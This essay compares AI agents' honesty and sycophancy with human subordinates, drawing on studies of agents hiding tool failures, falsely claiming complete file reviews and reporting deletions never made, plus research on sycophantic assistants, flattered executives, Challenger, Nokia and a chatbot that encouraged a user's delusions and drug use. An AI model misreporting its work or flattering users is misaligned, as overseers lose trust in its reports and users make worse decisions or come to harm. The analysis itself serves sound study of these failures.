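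The test was harsh in that the instructions for the reading tasks told the agent that the attached file contained everything it needed, and some prompts demanded a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer. Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made concealment much more frequent. An employee filling in a form with four boxes and no space for comments might also tick one without reporting the problem.

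The agents' rates also cover only jobs in which something failed. If an agent can't open a file in one job out of 50 and conceals 80% of those failures, it hides a failure in 1.6% of its jobs. Project managers' 40% is a share of all their reports on risky projects, whether or not anything had gone wrong, so it isn't comparable with Kimi-k2's 97.5%.

### When an agent could have done the job

Deliberately broken tools might make agents look worse than they are in normal use. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models with everything in working order. They asked the models to review collections of files, for example to check a payments service before its release or vet a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in all at once. The researchers put no pressure on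 the agents in the prompts and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

The researchers used the log to work out which files each agent had opened, counting a file if the log showed a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An AI judge then compared each agent's report with the list of files. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, either because the agent claimed to have read everything or because it didn't mention that it had missed files.

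| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left a gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The models' honesty ranking depends heavily on whether omissions count. Grok 4.6 made the fewest false claims, so it would rank first if omissions were ignored. But it left a gap unmentioned in more than half of its runs, which looks more like employee silence. When Opus 5 didn't admit a gap, it always made a false claim, which looks more like a false status report. In total, 36% of its runs were misleading, the lowest share of the 12 models.

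Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A good reviewer may reasonably skip some files, and skipping them wouldn't have mattered much if these agents had still found everything important.

Some agents split the work among other agents, called subagents, and combined their findings. When Smyth and colleagues required this, agents covered more files, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. The researchers also quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. A chain of agents could therefore suffer from upward filtering, as companies do, if the top agent accepts favorable reports from below.

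In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 sessions from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session where possible and compared it with the record of the work. Of the 435 usable reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not fully support.

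In a separate collection of reports that users had challenged, about 69% of the disputed claims overstated success. One agent changed code to repair a database and said that this would ensure the missing tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine discarded every block of instructions that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent did change the code and was wrong only about the result, which makes this look more like carelessness than a lie.

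Other cases are harder to excuse. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested agents under pressure. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its search quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. In another, Claude Sonnet had to add some items on Spotify and remove others. It added the items, gave up on the removals, marked the job complete and reported only the additions. Every statement in such a report could be true, just as a subordinate can make useful comments on floor space and leave out the late deliveries.

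### Would a colleague be this dishonest?

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, made the best-known complaint about agents' honesty in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. They tended to skip the harder parts and claim to have finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making that clear. He wrote that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest".

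Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly imagines Claude models as new employees at a non-profit. He guesses that they do their jobs well about 98% of the time, as far as anyone can tell, and seem to knowingly mislead their managers the other 2%. He considers that 2% fairly high compared with ordinary employees and thinks a person who behaved like Claude would have lost their job by now.

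Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that employees mislead their managers too, and sometimes brag about it to each other, but are better than AI at not getting caught. He agrees that AI probably cheats on assignments more often than people do, although he is unsure how often people cheat. Kokotajlo accepts that people have the same faults, but thinks they have them to a lesser degree.

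Greenblatt's description of the behaviour holds up well. He warned that his use of agents was unusual and probably made the problem more visible, but Smyth and colleagues found much the same behaviour in newer models on feasible, fairly ordinary jobs. When Opus 5 hadn't opened every file, it falsely claimed a full review 59% of the time.

Greenblatt's comparison with a colleague is less secure. If managers do make 40% of their reports on risky projects too rosy, overselling is common among people nobody would call pathological. But calling a late project "on track" is arguably a milder fault than claiming to have read an unopened file, since the first is partly a matter of judgment. Greenblatt also points out that traits that go together in people need not go together in AI. A colleague who regularly lied about finishing work would probably be untrustworthy in other ways, but an agent may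 have learned this one habit from badly designed training rewards.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted 6,623 failures described by users and found that in 127 of them, or 1.9%, the agent achieved apparent success without doing what the user really wanted. This looks close to Kokotajlo's 2%, but it is a share of failures, not of tasks. If agents failed at a fifth of their tasks, that would be about 0.4% of tasks. Users could also report only the failures they had noticed. Smyth and colleagues cite a different analysis of coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misbehaviour, so the two studies evidently counted different things.

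As an estimate of misleading reports on large jobs, 2% is far too low. About 55% of all the runs in Smyth and colleagues' study, including the complete ones, ended in a misleading report. Yet small rates and large ones can describe the same agent. If a report contains 23 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.98²³ = 37%

This happens to match Yang and colleagues' result. A developer who checked single claims would think the agent was quite reliable, even though more than a third of its reports had something wrong with them. Kokotajlo also wrote of *knowingly* misleading a manager, but neither study measured what the agents knew.

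Shah's argument could reverse the comparison altogether. Suppose that an employee hides a failure in 4% of tasks and gets caught one time in ten, while an agent does so in 3% of tasks and gets caught half the time. The manager discovers hidden failures in

0.04 × 0.1 = 0.4% of the employee's tasks

0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5% of the agent's tasks

The agent would look nearly four times worse despite being the more honest of the two.

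AI agents may have a worse reputation than employees for hiding failures partly because they are easier to check. Researchers can compare an agent's report with a full log of its actions, but no employer has a comparable record of what an employee read, tried and gave up on. This is only a possibility, because no study has measured how often employees get caught. Agents could well hide failures more often and also be easier to catch.

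### Error, omission or deceit

The studies disagree about whether deception requires a purpose. *DecepEval* (2026) defines it as an agent misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of its objectives. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, an agent that sincerely but wrongly reports success is deceiving the user. The database agent meets the second definition but probably not the first.

Agents misreport their own progress in ways that look like honest mistakes. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, told agents to label the stage a task had reached, such as ready to act, partly done or completed, and compared the labels with the true state of the task. In a scripted version of the test, the model with the largest gap reported correctly at 97.4% of checkpoints where the task was finished but at only 8.2% of earlier ones. Much of that gap came from agents leaving out the label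 or continuing to work when they should have reported.

In a more natural test, with simulated customers, seven of 11 models nearly always gave a label and the other four rarely did. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but no more than 11.5% of the time in between. Among the five models that were least accurate in the middle of a task, 82–90% of the wrong labels there understated the agent's progress by naming a stage it had already passed, and only 10–18% claimed that the task was complete.

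GPT-6 Astra no longer had this difficulty. Ignoring some faulty formatting, it named the stage correctly every time in the middle of a task. But it recognized that a task was complete only 48.1% of the time, and otherwise named an earlier stage. Wang and colleagues note that some agents may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. This caution is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to claim success. But the labels were for software, and an agent might handle them differently from a report to a person.

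If agents misreport their work out of honest confusion, they should sometimes understate it, whereas a wish to look good should lead them to overstate it. Smyth and colleagues' categories can't be used to test this, because they group together all runs in which the agent opened every file, regardless of what it then said about them. The agents' false claims did contradict a log they could consult, so they had the information they needed to be accurate, but they may have overlooked it.

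Omissions are even more ambiguous. When Grok 4.6 didn't mention the unread files, it may have been hiding them, or it may have treated them as irrelevant. Researchers have the same trouble with employees. Keil and colleagues distinguish withholding from misrepresentation, but they count only *deliberate* omissions as withholding, and a silent project manager may not have noticed the problem. Researchers can at least ask employees about their motives in confidence. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about rewards, like the one on o3, give much better evidence of intent than a false report alone.

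Greenblatt attributes most of the behaviour to something like subconscious habits and motivated reasoning, and he doesn't think the agents he used were lying in the ordinary sense. He had never seen one of Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent. His view is therefore closer to Shah's than his comparison with a dishonest colleague suggests.

### Asking directly

A manager may not care whether an omission was intentional if a simple question reveals it. Greenblatt found that when he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically answered immediately that it hadn't. It was less forthcoming with an AI reviewer and often made excuses, such as calling the missing part future work. His evidence is personal experience with two models, but it suggests that the final report omitted information that was available all along.

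Asking in advance is less effective. Smyth and colleagues' prompts already told agents to explain how they had scoped the review, and most agents whose review was incomplete still gave a misleading account. Agents may too easily satisfy a request for a general description with a confident summary. The question "Which files did you not open?" would be harder to answer that way, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test it.

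An agent's admission also doesn't prove that it did anything wrong, since models often abandon correct answers when a user objects. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. The records showed a problem with 339 of these (86%) and were inconclusive for the other 56, so most of the admissions were justified. But the collection included only cases in which the agent admitted a fault, so it can't show how often agents deny one.

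Even an unreliable answer can be useful. Suppose that 40% of an agent's reports are misleading and that, when asked, it admits a problem in 90% of those and in 20% of the accurate ones. If it admits a problem, the chance that the report was misleading is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%

If it still reports that everything is fine, the chance falls from 40% to about 8%. These numbers are invented. The question would be much less informative if the agent had been trained to defend its reports.

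If someone has kept the log, the manager can also ask a different model to check the report against it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with its log and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, and 93% when its instructions were based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had already identified.

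Employees seem to respond worse to pointed questions from people with power over them. Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people about nine IT projects in one US state, where an oversight board could cut off the projects' funding. On some projects, staff who thought the auditors were unfair used defensive tactics, which made the auditors more suspicious and the staff more defensive. An agent that admits it didn't read a file has no career to protect. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees did tell researchers what they had kept from their bosses, but the researchers had promised them confidentiality.

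## Does being flattered or agreed with lead to worse decisions?

Flattery and agreement can worsen decisions even when nobody hides a failure. Chief executives who were flattered and agreed with more were less likely to change a failing strategy, although they heard as much bad news as other executives. Whether an AI assistant's agreement worsens decisions depends on what it is compared with. An assistant that favoured its users' views still improved their decisions slightly compared with no advice. But people were less willing to apologize after an assistant took their side in a personal conflict than after one told them they were wrong.

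### Flattered chief executives

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied 451 chief executives of American public companies with more than $100 million in sales. In 2001 they sent questionnaires to the executives and to the directors and senior managers they dealt with, 3,135 of whom replied. On average, respondents said they had complimented the executive 3.64 times in twelve months in a way that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight on a strategic issue. They had also agreed with the executive about strategy 3.31 times without fully sharing the opinion. Counts of how often people flatter someone powerful are rare, but these don't show what share of conversations included flattery, so they don't provide the missing human baseline for assistants.

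In an earlier interview, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch. The whole industry was recovering at the time, which might have been the main reason for the turnaround, "but I didn't mention that".

To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked the executives to rate their own strategic judgment and leadership against those of other chief executives. They also asked the directors and managers to rate the executives, and subtracted those ratings from the executives' own. They then measured how much each company's strategy changed over the next two years, in areas such as advertising, research spending, debt and the range of products.

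Executives with high social status, such as those with board seats and elite degrees, received more flattery. Executives who were flattered more were more overconfident, and overconfident executives made fewer changes to their strategy when their companies were doing worse than competitors. Companies that kept the same strategy tended to continue doing badly.

The first links are modest. Flattery and overconfidence had a correlation of 0.24, about as weak as the link between ingratiation and ratings in workplaces. The correlation between overconfidence and later strategic change was −0.26. If flattery discouraged change only by making executives overconfident, its own correlation with change should be about

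0.24 × −0.26 = −0.06

The actual figure was −0.29. This check is rough because the simple correlations include thriving companies and ignore the other factors in the full model, which does support the path through overconfidence. But overconfidence seems to explain only a small part of the link. Agreement may convince executives that a strategy is sound without making them think better of themselves, or a complacent boardroom may produce both the flattery and the lack of change.

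Park and colleagues also estimated that, in companies that were performing poorly, an increase in flattery of one standard deviation eventually raised an executive's chance of dismissal by 64%. An increase of that size would take an executive from the average level of flattery to above about 84% of the others. The 64% is a relative increase, so a 10% chance of dismissal would become about 16%. This estimate depends on a chain of four steps, from flattery to overconfidence, an unchanged strategy, poor results and dismissal, and it is much less certain than the estimates for the early steps.

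An additional check provides the most useful result for separating flattery from hidden bad news. The researchers asked how often people had given the executive negative information about matters such as performance and competitors, and found no significant relationship with flattery. In this sample, flattery didn't seem to stop bad news from reaching executives, but it may have affected what they did about it. For example, a manager with flattering colleagues could know that the shelving will be late and still keep the March date.

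These findings don't prove that flattery caused the decisions, because nobody assigned it at random. Overconfident people may invite praise or choose company that provides it. The main results held after adjusting for narcissism and for how highly others rated the executive. They also held after adjusting for earlier overconfidence among the 313 executives with two years of data. Unmeasured causes could still explain the results.

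The data on flattery came from people's memories, and fewer than half of the people sent questionnaires replied. Executives and their acquaintances agreed closely on how often the compliments had occurred, with an average agreement score of 0.84 out of 1. This agreement is reassuring, but it is surprisingly high for two people recalling a year of small remarks. No one seems to have published an independent replication or a challenge to the data.

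For most executives in the study, subordinates were a small share of the potential flatterers. The rest were mainly directors and managers at other companies, although Kellogg School of Management (2012), the business school where Stern worked, describes the praise as coming from subordinates. The results were much the same whether or not subordinates were included. Still, a chief executive may take a compliment from another company's director more seriously than one from someone whose pay the executive controls.

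### Three minutes with an agreeable assistant

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) chose at random who received sycophantic advice, so they could test its causal effect on decisions. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest savings or how much tax somebody owed. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then had no chat, a chat of about three minutes with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with an assistant instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, both since superseded.

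Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. To see whether this pushed people further towards the answer they already favoured, the researchers compared the average choices of people who had initially leaned towards a high answer with those of people who had leaned towards a low one. Without a chat, the two groups' averages were 1.03 standard deviations apart.

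| | Ordinary assistant | Extra-sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that favoured the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Effect on people leaning towards a high answer | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Effect on people leaning towards a low answer | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in the gap between them | −0.216 | −0.033 |

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between the groups by about a fifth. The extra-sycophantic one had no significant effect compared with no chat, so the additional sycophancy removed most of the narrowing but didn't widen the gap.

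A reply can favour the user's view and still mention something the user has overlooked. One participant was inclined to commit to many paid counting jobs. The assistant said this could increase earnings but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected. Someone who already wants the money probably learns more from the warning than the encouragement.

In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced errors slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. In decisions without one, moving away from an initial leaning isn't necessarily better. If someone planned to give a stranger $2 but gave $1.50 after the chat, nobody can say which choice was right. Participants became more certain that they had chosen well. The extra-sycophantic assistant increased their certainty more than the ordinary one did, but appeared to reduce their errors less.

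Some of the narrowing may also have been noise. Three of the decisions had only two options, so anyone who changed their mind at random had to move away from their initial leaning. When the researchers replaced these three choices with participants' certainty about the better option, the overall narrowing fell to 0.13. Noise can't explain the improvement in accuracy, though, and 25 of the 30 decisions showed some movement away from the initial leaning.

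In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a sycophantic assistant pulled people back from their initial leanings, even though the sycophancy itself pushed them further towards those leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that the assistant would push people further towards their initial leanings. Only 2.4% correctly predicted both the assistant's overall effect and the effect of sycophancy itself.

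The researchers sent the opening messages from the experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The experiment's ordinary assistant was more sycophantic than about 65% of these models, and its extra-sycophantic version was more sycophantic than all of them. The models had not become significantly more sycophantic since 2024.

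The researchers also compared three parts of sycophancy: one-sided arguments, agreement and flattering language. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how an assistant affected choices, and flattery was the weakest predictor. If that holds for the warehouse plan, hearing three reasons for March and none against would sway the manager more than a compliment would.

### Being told you were right

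People may respond differently when the question is whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute in which Reddit users had judged the original poster to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds.

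| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures show the difference between the sycophantic and critical versions on seven-point scales. Repairing the relationship included apologizing and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those given critical advice. The sycophantic replies considered the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain the difference.

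These effects are much larger than those in the economic decisions, but they measure something else. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second assistant would have objected to whatever the user had done, so it was not candid. The 1.04-point difference might come from the approval, the criticism or both.

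No group in the experiments received neutral advice or went without advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. Reddit users had condemned the behaviour in the imagined disputes, but nobody established who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

Participants thought the sycophantic replies were better and said they were more likely to return to the assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people rated the extra-sycophantic assistant as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Participants who used it were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again, although this difference was only marginally significant. Both results make sense if people prefer agreement to condemnation but don't want more agreement than assistants already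 provide. A developer would then have a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy but not to increase it.

### More confidence without more knowledge

Someone who reasons perfectly can still go wrong if an assistant selects evidence to suit them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves this for a person who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and assumes the assistant's examples are typical.

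Here is a small version with invented numbers. The manager thinks there is a 60% chance that the supplier is reliable, which would mean 80% of its deliveries arrive on time. Otherwise it is unreliable, and only 20% arrive on time. If the manager hears about one punctual delivery, the probability that the supplier is reliable should rise to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

A late delivery should lower it to 27%.

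Now suppose that the manager tells the assistant that the supplier is reliable. A sycophantic assistant picks examples as though this were true, so it mentions a punctual delivery 80% of the time, whatever the records as a whole look like. On average, the manager's confidence rises to

(0.8 × 86%) + (0.2 × 27%) = 74%

If the supplier is unreliable, an example picked at random from the records would have lowered the manager's confidence to 39% on average. Every delivery the sycophantic assistant mentions may be genuine, but the manager goes wrong by treating a selected example as a typical one.

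A manager with the same doubts might instead have told the assistant that the supplier was unreliable. The assistant would then have picked mostly late deliveries, and the manager's belief in the supplier would have fallen to 39%. If 60% of such managers say "reliable" and 40% say "unreliable", their average belief after the conversation is

(0.6 × 74%) + (0.4 × 39%) = 60%

Each manager tends to become more confident in whatever they said first, but as a group the managers have learned nothing about the supplier. A human subordinate who mentions only the punctual deliveries would have the same effect as an AI adviser.

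Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they gave their best guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, an assistant based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
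|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", an assistant trying to confirm the guess might offer 8, 10 and 12, which also fits the real rule. The participant would feel more confident without having ruled anything out. An assistant with no special instructions had much the same effect. About 94% of its users failed to find the rule, yet on average they finished more confident than they started.

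A fifth version praised participants' thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to choose. Its users found the rule 11.8% of the time, so praise doesn't appear to have been the main problem. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the balance of arguments matters more than flattering language.

The random sequences were a demanding comparison because few people who consult an assistant about a hunch could otherwise get a series of unbiased examples. The experiment had no group that played without AI. The unmodified assistant may also have been trying to help participants check their guesses rather than to please them. The difference in confidence is less certain because 16.1% of those who received random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who received confirming ones.

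Batista and Griffiths also summarize a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, in which short conversations with sycophantic AI made people more certain of their opinions and more likely to consider themselves better than average. This is close to the overconfidence that Park and colleagues measured in chief executives. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in Rathje's study did not affect people's political attitudes. Only models instructed to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did.

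### Why the studies disagree

The AI studies seem to contradict each other largely because they compare sycophantic advice with different things. Suppose the shelving will take 12 weeks (again an invented number) and the manager has to decide how long to allow.

| Adviser | Weeks the manager allows | Error in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| A sycophantic assistant that mentions one late delivery | 8 | 4 |
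| A candid assistant | 11 | 1 |
| An assistant that objects to everything | 20 | 8 |

The error with the sycophantic assistant is two weeks smaller than with no advice, but three weeks larger than with candid advice. Conlon and Schwardmann made the first comparison. Batista and Griffiths made one similar to the second, but used unbiased examples instead of candid advice. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with one closer to the bottom row.

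The harm therefore depends on what the assistant replaces. A manager who consults a sycophantic assistant may make a worse decision than if they had asked a frank colleague, but a better one than if they had consulted nobody. If the only alternative was a subordinate who always agrees, the assistant might make little difference.

The kind of decision probably matters too. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had no personal stake in their first leaning, which they had formed a few minutes before the final choice. By contrast, all but two of the chief executives who answered Park and colleagues' survey felt at least somewhat responsible for their company's strategy, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were judging their own conduct.

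Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, but the moral decisions they studied were about matters such as sharing money rather than admitting a fault. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm when someone's identity or ego is involved. This could easily apply to a manager who wrote the warehouse plan and has already presented it to head office. Participants also forecast earnings, but they were members of the public forecasting for a hypothetical company, so managers forecasting for their own businesses might respond differently.

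The studies also cover different lengths of time. The chief executives had been flattered for a year, often by several people, and the researchers followed their companies for years afterwards. The AI experiments involved short conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann's results stayed much the same over ten decisions, but each decision was about something new. A manager may discuss the same plan with an assistant every week, and the assistant's stored notes or earlier messages could make each conversation start from the conclusions of the last.

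In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less. This is somewhat reassuring about regular use, but the weekly users may just have been better at asking questions, and nobody has shown that months of use made them better at it.

### Is flattery from a machine easier to discount?

In research that Park and colleagues review, people readily recognized flattery aimed at somebody else but were less cynical when they were the target. A manager may therefore fail to doubt a subordinate's praise, even though the subordinate may want a promotion. People examine a welcome message less critically and search their memories for past successes that support it. Praise can have some influence even when the recipient suspects it is insincere.

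Skilled flatterers are also harder to suspect. Some directors and managers present a compliment as a request for advice, or first mention a political party or religious organization they share with the executive. Park and colleagues found that flattery at poorly performing companies was associated with even less strategic change when it was more sophisticated. Favourable press coverage had no significant relationship with strategic change once the researchers accounted for flattery, perhaps because executives respect other business leaders' opinions more than journalists'.

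Observers are less easily fooled by flattery than the person being flattered. In a series of studies with 4,612 participants, *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found that leaders who grant favours to flatterers often seem naive to observers, and that this can also affect what observers think of the organization. A boss who falls for flattery therefore risks some embarrassment, and a colleague might point it out, whereas a user usually accepts an assistant's praise in private.

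An assistant's agreement could also be more convincing than a subordinate's because the assistant has no visible motive, although some people distrust anything a machine tells them. The closest test is Cheng and colleagues' second experiment. All the replies came from AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply as better. However, the label made no significant difference to how far a sycophantic reply changed participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

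Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by sycophancy. In their comments, participants often described sycophantic assistants as objective, fair or honest. If managers see an assistant as neutral and a subordinate as self-interested, they may discount the assistant's agreement less than the subordinate's. But the supposedly human adviser in the experiment was a stranger with nothing to gain, so the experiment didn't test how much people discount agreement from someone whose pay they control.

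Being aware of the problem in general may not help much either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants who named flattery or sycophancy as a major concern when asked what they disliked about AI responded to the ordinary assistant much like everyone else. A suspicious manager can ignore compliments but still not know which arguments against a plan the adviser left out.

No study appears to have randomly assigned the same decision-makers to a human yes-man and a sycophantic assistant. A direct test would need managers with real plans, subordinates with something to gain by agreeing, and an assistant with access to the same records. It would also need one group that received candid advice and another that received none. Without them, the test could show which adviser led to worse decisions, but not whether either was better than no advice.

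## How do the gravest failures compare, and what does scale change?

Experiments on everyday decisions can't show how bad the worst cases get. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is one of the best-documented organizational disasters, because an official inquiry took testimony on who knew about the danger and whom they told. The gravest harms alleged against AI assistants are delusions and suicides, and courts have yet to decide whether assistants caused them. The people who launched Challenger didn't hear the bad news, whereas the lawsuits over AI are largely about assistants that agreed with or encouraged their users.

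### Challenger

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how warnings about the seals did not reach the people who decided to launch.

NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. At Level IV, contractors certified their own parts, and Morton Thiokol did this for the boosters. Level III consisted of project managers such as Lawrence Mulloy, who was responsible for the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle program at Level II, and Jesse Moore chaired the final review at Level I.

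NASA had known since 1982 that an O-ring failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal failed on a 1985 flight, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. Moore and Aldrich didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, and the launch certificates didn't mention the O-rings.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for the morning was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). In a first teleconference, Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested telling Aldrich. But Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising "some questions and issues" and didn't tell Aldrich.

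That evening, Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning, and another Marshall official, George Hardy, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's team then left the call for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol returned to the call with a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

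| Warning | Who had it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Past O-ring damage and the six waivers | Mulloy | Missing from the launch certificates |
| Thiokol's concerns that afternoon | Reinartz | He decided not to tell Aldrich |
| Written advice against launching below 53°F | Mulloy, Reinartz and Hardy | Thiokol reversed it, and Aldrich and Moore never heard of it |
| The engineers' opposition after the reversal | Thiokol's managers | They gave NASA only the new recommendation |

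The engineers argued their case for hours and gave up only at the end. Boisjoly's explanation suggests that he stopped because he had had his say and saw no point in doing more, rather than out of fear.

Further up the hierarchy, the problem was that managers filtered what they reported. Mulloy called Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to say that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea, but he didn't mention the argument over the O-rings. He later testified that the argument was a Level III issue and that Level III had resolved it. This resembles the subordinate who gives useful advice about floor space but leaves out the supplier, except that Mulloy may have believed there was nothing left to report.

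The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Marshall's director, William Lucas, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. People naturally say such things after a disaster, but a written warning from the booster's manufacturer would have been hard to ignore.

Silence wasn't the only cause. The Rogers Commission traces the accident to a faulty joint design that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize, then failed to fix, and finally accepted as a flight risk. A frank call to Aldrich might have saved this crew, but the joint would still have been dangerous at the next cold-weather launch.

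The evidence was also ambiguous. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the added risk from cold. Thiokol normally had to prove that its boosters were ready, but its head of engineering testified that the company tried that night to prove they would fail and couldn't. Even if every warning had reached the top, managers who demanded that kind of proof might still have launched.

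### Nokia

Nokia dominated the global mobile phone market in 2005 but had lost the smartphone contest by 2010. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, attribute much of the loss to fear. Their evidence, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Who Killed Nokia?*, includes 76 interviews with top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

At Nokia, top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers mostly feared other people inside the company. Huy (2016) explains in *Leaders who can read collective emotions are more effective* that middle managers worried about losing status and resources while management pressed departments to deliver more and faster.

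This fear kept important information from middle managers from reaching senior ones, according to the business magazine INTHEBLACK. Senior managers focused on new phones for the short term and neglected their biggest long-term problem, the lack of an operating system that could match Apple's. Executives have less reason to prioritize software when they don't hear how badly it is going.

Vuori and Huy name fear as a cause of Nokia's fall, but don't claim it was the only one. They reject the three explanations executives usually give: inferior technology, complacency and failure to see the iPhone coming. It seems hard to rule out inferior technology so completely, because hiding the state of the software does much less damage if the software is good.

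The evidence about Nokia is also weaker than the evidence about Challenger. The Challenger commission could check testimony against documents from the night before the launch, whereas Nokia's managers were explaining a famous failure, and some may have found it easier to blame fear than bad judgment. Nokia might also have failed even if its managers had been more candid, since BlackBerry lost its lead in smartphones too.

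### Delusions, suicides and the lawsuits

The most serious complaint about agreeable assistants is that they reinforce delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, but he survived.

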